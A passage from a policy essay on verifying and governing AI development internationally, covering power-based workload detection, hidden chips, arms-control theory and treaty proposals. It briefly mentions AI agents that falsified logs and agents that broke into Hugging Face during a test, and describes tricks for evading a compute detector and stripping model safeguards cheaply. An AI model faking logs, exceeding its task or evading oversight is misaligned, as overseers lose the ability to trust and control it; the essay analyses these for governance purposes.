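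- Sensors that measure physical signals such as power use, combined with a rerun of part of the declared work.
- Protected channels for whistleblowers.
- Interviews with staff.
- Ordinary intelligence gathering.

The checks that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but their value depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect the technical checks to remain evadable until research advances substantially. They also warn that some older chips may need replacing because their security is too weak.

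Power measurement has made the most visible progress since then. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained AI models, ran finished ones or did unrelated work. Software told these three activities apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training stands out because the chip's power use dips periodically, when it pauses its heavy calculation to update the model's weights.

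Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool their own detector in four ways, for example by mixing real training with decoy work. These tricks slowed training by 28–69%. When trained on any three of the tricks, the detector caught the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. The exception was a method that trains only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between stretches of ordinary use. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for the dip in power.

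This is an impressive result for a probe that does not depend on the operator's honesty. The operator controls the software that produces the chip's own readings, and OpenAI's agents have already shown that logs can be false. But the experiment used only one chip. In a cluster of 10,000, a 3% error rate would mean 300 wrong readings at any moment. Repeated measurements would remove many random errors, but they would not help against a trick that works every time. The newer *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses a single chip to test its detectors, which compare the chip's power use with a recording of the work its owner declared.

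*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspector's task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding those that already exist outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two are technically feasible. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, or governments could stop the few factories that make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of inspection, and it gets harder as sites get smaller.

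A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

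Sales records help but leave large gaps. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. A tenth of those, or 100,000 chips, would be enough in one place for a run of 10^26 FLOP every month. Hiding that many would be difficult because they need a great deal of power and many staff, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out.

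Some chips also disappear from the records because people smuggle them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, which together could have performed 10^24 FLOP in six days, or 10^26 in about a year and a half.

### What chip inspectors would miss

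Even a perfect count of chips and training runs would miss several of the dangers on governments' lists, most clearly biological design tools. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model that writes genetic sequences, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold. An inspectorate could set a lower limit for biological models, but it would then have to find sites with about 1,000 chips, enough to repeat that training in about nine weeks.

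Copied models also escape inspection. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, others can use the model without repeating the training that inspectors would have noticed. Changing the model takes hardly any computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 US cents, and concludes that governments should build checks into the hardware that runs models, since restricting downloads may drive users to places that nobody supervises. Such checks might work for new chips in large data centres, but they would do little about the ordinary computers that already run smaller models.

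A limit on training also does not restrict how intensively an owner can use a finished model. The owner can run thousands of copies at once, let each one reason for longer, or connect them to new tools. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a treaty that counted only training would not have covered their activity. Inspectors with power meters might have seen that the chips were running a model, but chips also run models to answer customers' questions.

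Military computing is the largest gap. The chemical treaty covers military bases, but the NPT lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from inspection for some military uses, such as fuelling submarines. Armed forces would probably demand at least as broad an exemption for data centres used for intelligence or for planning operations. A government could then move its most dangerous training to those sites, but it might refuse to sign a treaty without the exemption.

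### How much a rival can safely see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments keep inspectors out because an inspector who can see whether a country is cheating can usually see other things too, such as where its defences are weak. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking or by building up its own forces. They think the explanation most people give first for the scarcity of arms control, that governments fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a government that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors in.

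A simplified version of their model shows how a deal can fail. Leaving out discounting, an inspected country will keep an agreement if:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

Here S is the joint gain from a deal, λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch one that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S = 5, λ = 0.2, G = 20 and k = 1. The condition becomes 1 + 4τ ≥ 3, so inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detection. If G rises to 25, they need at least 75%.

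Suppose the country can tolerate inspections only up to a 60% chance of detection, because anything more intrusive would show its rival how to defeat it. A deal is then possible with the smaller prize but not with the larger one, even though both sides would gain from that deal too and neither has to be lying. The numbers are invented, but AI seems to be a hard case for similar reasons. Leaders who expect a decisive advantage from the best model see G as very large, and the sites that inspectors would visit hold some of their country's most valuable secrets.

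Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness, and the great powers limited mainly large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors after its sites were bombed also fits the argument, although Iran may have something to hide as well.

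Vaynman and a co-author later extended the argument to dual-use technology. They compared 24 technologies on whether an observer can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely armies and the economy use them. Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like enriching it for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. But nuclear plants are few and separate from most other activity, so a visit reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Cyber weapons and satellites are harder cases because their military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and they are connected to almost everything. Arms control has nearly always failed for such technologies, and the two researchers expect AI to become one of them.

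That forecast seems right for AI in general, and certainly for the software in a drone or a headquarters. It is less convincing for very large training runs, which look more like nuclear plants because few companies can afford them and they need conspicuous buildings. But the same buildings also serve banks, hospitals and sometimes armies, so an inspector checking on training could learn about those users too.

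Better instruments might ease the conflict. An inspector who reads a power meter does not need to see a model's weights, which China is unwilling to show outsiders. Power readings can still carry risks, since Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. A treaty might therefore specify a meter that takes readings less often, if further research confirms that this protects secrets. Its readings could still reveal training while exposing less about everything else.

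According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or unrest at home can make arms control possible between enemies. If so, Washington and Beijing might sign an agreement in a few years even if the trade-off is too severe in 2026.

### Treaties that would send in inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development. Four would forbid training above a compute threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. This thousandfold disagreement among people who all favour strict rules shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

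The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. That many chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

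The ban would stop developers from training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and financial markets would suffer. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, would probably cause human extinction. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand could reject the treaty because of the same drawbacks.

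They believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings cast some doubt on that, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips could break the ban in a month and satellites would probably not detect it. The low limit still leaves a margin, since a violator that small would remain far behind the 2026 frontier unless its methods improved.

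*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that AI would continue to improve through new algorithms and data if governments controlled only computing, so the proposal also restricts research. The restrictions would also cover work that undermines inspection, such as ways to train one model across many small sites. They are probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can memorize a better algorithm and take it abroad, whereas inspectors can count the chips in a building.

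Belfield's proposal is milder and follows the nuclear system more closely. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulators, check that they applied them, and help share AI's benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. As in the NPT, countries would accept inspection in return for technology. That offer might attract Brazil or Malaysia, but it would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design the chips, or on China, which is trying to make its own.

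Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the network of government testing institutes. That was reasonable in September 2024, but the summits have since moved away from safety, and the network's testing has not led to an inspectorate.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying less on visits and more on the chips themselves. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines a register of chips with hardware that stops working above a set amount of training or without a current licence. This could reduce the number of inspectors who enter sensitive sites, but the paper concedes that some of the hardware is not ready. A remote off switch also creates a new fear, since neither China nor the American military would readily install chips that the other side might be able to disable.

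Preparations could begin before anyone agrees on a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting early to track chips and build data centres that rivals can all trust, partly because national regulators could use the same tools. Scher and colleagues also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions in stages. The chemical and nuclear inspectorates had decades to develop their methods. If governments wait for a crisis before testing tools to verify an AI treaty, those tools probably won't be ready when the treaty needs them.

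### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Critics think the nuclear comparison has misled people about what is possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and sets out the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, harder to detect and quick to change, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks.

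Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. Private companies also run most of the world's chemical industry, and the OPCW inspects them. Satellites can detect the sites of large AI training runs, at least for now. But there is no good answer yet to the speed of change in AI, which might make a limit on computing out of date before inspectors are trained to verify it. The IAEA took 40 years from its founding to reach the Additional Protocol, and Belfield accepts that a comparable system for AI could take decades.

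Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn from nuclear history without believing that AI resembles uranium. They can borrow its concepts, use its failures as warnings, and take ambitious ideas more seriously because governments once did. If a nuclear method would fail for AI, finding out why is also useful. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an atomic-style agency for AI would work.

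One of those warnings concerns the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. According to one of the works that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because its leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A treaty that froze computing power at its present level would give China much the same reason to refuse.

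## Models that work without inspectors

Few international rules depend on inspectors. Governments have cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals and tightened their banking laws mostly without foreign inspections. They complied because they accepted the same science, wanted access to markets or needed something that only a few suppliers sold, and sometimes because they had just lived through a disaster. Each reason supports a different kind of arrangement, and some of these arrangements suit AI much better than others.

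### Shared science and the ozone treaty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has no power over anyone's emissions. Scientists review the published research, and delegates from the panel's 195 member governments then go through a draft summary line by line. Any delegation can object to a sentence, but the scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved this way. In 2021 every member, including the large oil exporters, approved a summary stating that people had unequivocally warmed the planet.

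Line-by-line approval also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut from one summary the figures that sorted emissions by countries' income. Accepting the science has not been enough to make governments act on it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

The panel is also slow. It has completed six full assessments in 37 years, or one about every 74 months, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI conference borrow the panel's methods. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would double more than 15 times between two assessments. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports every year and doesn't need governments to approve its reports line by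 line, so it is faster but easier to ignore. Experts convened by Oxford's Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) doubted that any single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict too much.

Agreement on the science achieved far more for the ozone layer, because governments attached three other things to it in the Montreal Protocol of 1987:

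- **Adjustable limits.** The original treaty required only a 50% cut in the main chemicals, called CFCs. If members can't reach consensus on a tighter limit, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limit then binds everyone without another round of ratification. By 1992 members had agreed on a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996.
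- **Trade measures.** Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.
- **Aid.** Richer members pay the extra costs of switching in poorer countries, through a fund with almost $1 billion for 2024–2026.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. In a serious breach after 2012, emissions of one banned chemical from eastern China rose by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. Air-monitoring stations detected the increase, and emissions fell again after a Chinese crackdown. Air monitoring took the place of inspectors in this case, but it can't do so for AI.

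The trade ban matters because it changes the payoffs. If trade restrictions cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 in the earlier example of an AI race, racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint, which gives each country 3, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to poorer countries. The first two are largely missing for AI. Experts disagree about loss of control, and no company sells a safe substitute for a frontier model, as chemical companies could for CFCs. A trade ban would also do little to restrain the United States, because its companies design most of the advanced chips that other countries would withhold.

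The adjustable limits are most worth copying. A fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date, so negotiators could put the threshold in an annex and let members tighten it by a weighted vote. The United States would probably refuse to be bound by a vote it might lose, but it might accept the procedure for something less sensitive, such as the list of tests that developers must run.

### Audits, blacklists and access to markets

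ICAO's aviation safety audits have consequences mainly because other governments act on them. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, and Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a red flag against Thailand that June. The country created a new regulator, re-examined the airlines that flew abroad and got the flag lifted 28 months later.

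Good audit results can be misleading, however. The American regulator had done well in ICAO's audits, but it left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Audits of AI oversight could easily miss the same weakness, because governments depend on a few companies for much of their technical knowledge.

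The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, is not based on a treaty. Its members send experts to review one another's rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" and a "black list" of countries that fall short, and banks treat business with those countries as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

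That pressure is strong, even though the FATF can't fine anyone. According to the FATF's 2022 review, the share of countries with satisfactory laws had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. But 97% of the countries assessed were still no more than moderately effective at getting banks and other businesses to prevent these crimes. Countries can satisfy much of the checklist by passing laws, which is easier than enforcing them.

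The FATF also applies its lists more leniently to powerful countries. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on the grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed certifying countries' oversight of civilian AI in a similar way. An International AI Organization would check whether each government had rules that met agreed standards and enforced them. Governments would still supervise the companies. Members would not import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or sell those countries chips and other inputs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body that would also give practical help to countries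 that can't yet meet the standards. Governments might not need a treaty to begin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that peer review on the FATF model could align national rules, such as those requiring cloud companies to know who their customers are.

Auditors would first need rules they can compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions' rules cover similar subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, 15 do so with a written description or by the kind of content a model produces. These definitions are harder to compare than numerical thresholds because two descriptions may sound alike and still cover different models.

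Many countries would also fail certification at first. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information and 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were. The conference says the results are not a ranking. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A certifier would have to set a low standard at first or exclude most of its potential members.

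Rivals would also have to trust the auditors. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers such as South Korea could certify systems for great powers that can't verify each other's claims. This is plausible for a country that both sides need. But South Korea depends on American military protection, so it might struggle to convince Beijing that it was neutral.

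Certification would probably work best on countries that import AI. If the United States failed certification, the certifier's other members would have to give up American chips and models to punish it, and few would. By contrast, Japan lost very little from the 2015 measures against Thailand.

### Supplier clubs and the rivals they leave out

The members of a supplier club agree on what they won't sell and to whom, so the club doesn't need the buyer's cooperation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so each member applies them through its own export laws.

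An early success delayed Pakistan's production of plutonium for weapons. In 1978 France, under heavy American pressure, backed out of selling Pakistan a large plant for extracting plutonium, and Pakistan did not start up its first reactor for producing weapons plutonium until 1998. But the club failed to close the other route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took enrichment designs from his workplace in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts piecemeal from Western companies. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

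The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with ingredients bought partly from Western companies. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union. If one member refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before making essentially the same sale. In 2021 the group added to its lists software that lets DNA synthesisers design and build working genetic elements. The lists can therefore cover some digital tools, though export laws generally exempt published software.

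Neither China nor Russia belongs to the Australia Group. Leaving out rivals makes agreement easier but leaves them free to sell. Admitting them has drawbacks too. Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology by consensus. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have struggled to update the arrangement's control lists, and the United States and its partners have coordinated some new controls on chip-making and quantum technology outside it. Al Ramiah and colleagues think such voluntary arrangements are useful for early coordination but too weak for frontier AI, because the incentives to defect are so strong.

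Several proposals would apply the club model to AI. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and limit non-members' access to essential inputs. The main objection is that such a club would deepen the divide between countries with and without advanced technology.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, could become a club of this kind. According to Chatham House, it is based on shared economic and security interests and does not claim common democratic values. One analyst Chatham House cites thinks this might make the coalition stronger. An AI supplier club led by the United States could slow China down, but China would have little reason to help it manage dangers that both countries face.

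### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Chatham House concluded in March 2026 that binding rules were close to impossible under normal conditions, and advised governments to prepare for the aftermath of a disaster by drafting treaties and holding them until political resistance collapsed. Governments would need to agree beforehand on a fixed core for each treaty, covering the main duties, the language and, in general terms, the means of enforcement. The rest would be modules that negotiators could match to the crisis. Existing institutions would have to be ready to enforce the treaty.

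Governments would also agree on "red lines" beforehand. For example, evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon might oblige governments to share threat reports at once. International organisations could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, could extend its crisis arrangements to market failures caused by AI.

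Chatham House's example of success is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. These replacement chemicals spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. A US-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments were willing to adopt it. The phase-down could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100.

Covid-19 had the scale and urgency to force cooperation, but cooperation failed because governments fought over the pandemic's origins, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines. In the pandemic agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2025, critical guidance on vaccine access and financing is still either missing or non-binding. Chatham House infers that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers alike, the relevant experts are trusted,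 and institutions for coordination already exist.

The Kigali Amendment is weak evidence for drafting treaties to use after a disaster, because no sudden disaster preceded it. Negotiators kept working within the Montreal Protocol, which already had almost universal membership, a fund and an amendment procedure. AI has none of these. A treaty drafted in advance can save months of negotiation, but it can't supply the trust that the protocol's members had built over almost 30 years.

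The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the idea. The danger was clear, but the direct harm fell mainly on one company, so the incident met at most part of the Chatham House description. The response was correspondingly modest. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that in September the prime ministers of Singapore, Canada and Australia backed the Norwegian and Finnish call for mandatory testing. The United States and China agreed that month to set up their incident channel, but neither step created a binding duty.

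The leaders who signed the call could start drafting now. One existing outline, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, includes a safety protocol that a core group could adopt first, with a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. It would prohibit the development of AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until developers had adequate safeguards. If American allies and China's partners prepared separately, each group might write its own draft, and a crisis would then speed up two rival treaties.

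### The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks

The Strategic Foresight Group's compact avoids a central regulator. Founding Fuel lists its five parts:

- An accord that defines unacceptable uses of AI in terms of the compact's two "ultimate dangers", weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- A protocol with common standards for identifying and managing extreme risks.
- An exchange for reports of incidents, near misses, newly found vulnerabilities and the results of adversarial tests.
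- A multilateral insurance facility.
- A "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, which a developer could release only with the approval of an independent body.

The two-key rule would have required the developers of a biological design tool like Evo 2 to get someone else's consent before publishing it. This safeguard is demanding, and it would apply at the last moment when refusal could still make a difference. It would not affect a developer in a country that did not adopt the rule.

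The incident exchange could also cover more than current law. A column published by GCSP suggests a 72-hour deadline and a definition of serious incidents that includes behaviour outside a system's intended limits. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service would probably have met that definition, although it seems to fall outside California's law.

Developers would pay for part of the compact through insurance premiums. The hope is that insurers would demand rigorous safety standards before covering a risky system, as they do for ships and factories. But AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* points out that the market can't currently insure extreme AI catastrophes, partly because there is no stable record of past losses from which to set prices. Experts on loss of control disagree about its probability by a factor of at least 1,000. For a disaster that would cost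 $1 trillion, the annual premium should be at least $1 billion if the yearly chance is one in 1,000, but $1 million would be enough if it is one in a million.

Insurance doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification that would have let insurers discipline risky customers as well as charge them more. Shipping is a more hopeful precedent. Clubs of shipowners jointly insure over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and have 170 years of claims to learn from. A pool of AI companies could probably cover a large cyberattack, with governments guaranteeing losses above some limit, but it couldn't cover human extinction because no one would be left to compensate.

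Any government could refuse to join. The compact would address this through what the Strategic Foresight Group calls demand-side governance, in which countries that buy AI set conditions for its use. They could require certification or insurance before a bank, hospital or ministry deployed a model. ICT4Peace reports that panellists at the launch discussed how countries in the global South could use procurement, the size of their markets and their minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep out dangerous models.

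This is the most original part of the design, because it gives countries without frontier developers a role beyond signing declarations. It should work reasonably well on companies that sell access to closed models and want large public contracts, but it would do little about a criminal who downloads a model for free. Buyers' leverage also depends on acting together, and many of the same governments are competing for American chips or Chinese investment. The United Arab Emirates, for example, may be the weaker party in its dealings with Nvidia.

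The compact's launch in July 2026 followed several years of diplomacy. According to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026), the group and the Future of Life Institute have steered talks among countries with substantial AI capabilities since January 2025. Before that, the group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy co-chaired a three-year dialogue among experts from the Security Council's five permanent members. Those contacts could help the proposal reach officials in Washington and Beijing. The centre's director, Thomas Greminger, supports the compact, but his endorsement is not independent because the centre is a long-standing partner of the group.

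### The World Internet Conference's framework

The other design gives the central role to the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025. The contributors included staff of Tencent and Alibaba Cloud as well as academics from Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia.

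They propose a global platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built around the UN's existing technology office. It would coordinate the UN's scattered AI work, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Members would gradually take on legal duties through conventions. The UN's scientific panel would help classify risks. Experts would discuss the routine ones, and the most serious would go to senior government leaders.

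Some of the proposed powers go well beyond anything in the Global Compact. Governments would have joint emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment or freezing financial flows. Reviewers would regularly publish assessments of whether countries had kept their promises. Governments, companies and members of the public could take disputes to binding arbitration.

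The money for poorer countries would come from AI development funds set up through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Richer governments finance most of those institutions, so they would probably pay most of the cost. Duties would vary with a country's level of development, as they do in climate treaties. This arrangement addresses what many governments say they want from AI diplomacy and could win a large majority in the General Assembly.

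A majority could create the platform over American objections, but it couldn't make the United States ratify a convention or accept arbitration. The framework gives Washington several reasons to refuse. It criticises export controls and rules made by "small cliques", and calls for shared management of computing power, data and chips. The United States would have to negotiate over its main advantage in a forum where it has one vote in 193.

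China might hesitate as well. Its officials favour a UN-centred system, but they have resisted giving outsiders access to model weights, and a serious review of compliance could lead to requests for it. Experts wrote the framework, and it does not commit Beijing to anything. Still, it is evidence that people at leading Chinese companies and universities were willing to put their names to oversight, emergency halts and binding arbitration.

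The World Internet Conference focuses its 2026 follow-up on five shared mechanisms: comparable safety evaluations, verification, incident reporting and joint response, governance of AI agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. It calls military AI an important part of the subject but does not examine it. Its proposals on testing and incidents are close to those of the Global Compact, so a government could support both on these points without choosing between buyers' leverage and the United Nations.

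### Which model fits which threat

The table also includes notification treaties, such as the one governments adopted after Chernobyl, because none of the four lighter models is designed for quick warnings.

| Function | Most suitable model | Biological threats | Cyber threats | Military threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Shared scientific assessment | Good fit, using laboratory trials and model tests | Good fit, using simulated networks | Poor fit, because armies keep their results secret |
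| Warn | Notification treaty | Through health authorities, within days | Through technical agencies, within hours | Between leaders, within minutes |
| Set standards | Audits backed by market access | DNA screening and tests before release | Tests before release and protection of model weights | Little leverage over armed forces |
| Restrict supply | Supplier club | Pathogens and laboratory equipment, but not published models | Advanced chips, but not published models | Advanced chips, with rivals outside the club |
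| Respond | Treaty drafted in advance | Trace the source and share vaccines | Stop the agent and share software fixes | Pause operations and open talks |

One scientific body could assess both biological and cyber threats, because the same general-purpose models create much of the risk in both fields and testers need the same kind of access to them. A branch of that body for military AI would have far less to study. Its scientists could study how commercial models behave in wargames, but they could not examine the classified software that a general staff uses.

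A single office could also receive the first warning in all three fields, because it may not be clear right away what kind of incident it is. Once the duty officers had a rough idea of the kind, they would pass the report to health authorities, technical agencies or national leaders. Governments would still need direct hotlines for nuclear incidents, since going through the office could delay them when they have only minutes to respond.

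Standard-setting could cover biology and cyberspace together. An AI auditor could ask every government whether it has a law, trained staff and the power to stop a release, and then use separate annexes, as ICAO does, for DNA suppliers and cyber tests. Armed forces would almost certainly stay outside such a system, since even ICAO's founding treaty does not apply to military aircraft.

Supply controls on biological goods and chips should stay separate. The United States and China both want to keep dangerous pathogens and DNA away from terrorists, so China could in principle join an arrangement for biological goods, but the two countries are direct opponents over chips. A single arrangement for both would bring the chip dispute into the field where they have the most reason to cooperate.

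Emergency response also needs separate bodies, because it depends on who can physically act. Health ministries control vaccines, while companies and network operators can shut down a runaway agent. Only a government's own commanders can stop its weapons from firing, so in a military incident a treaty could do little more than require commanders to pause and leaders to answer the phone.
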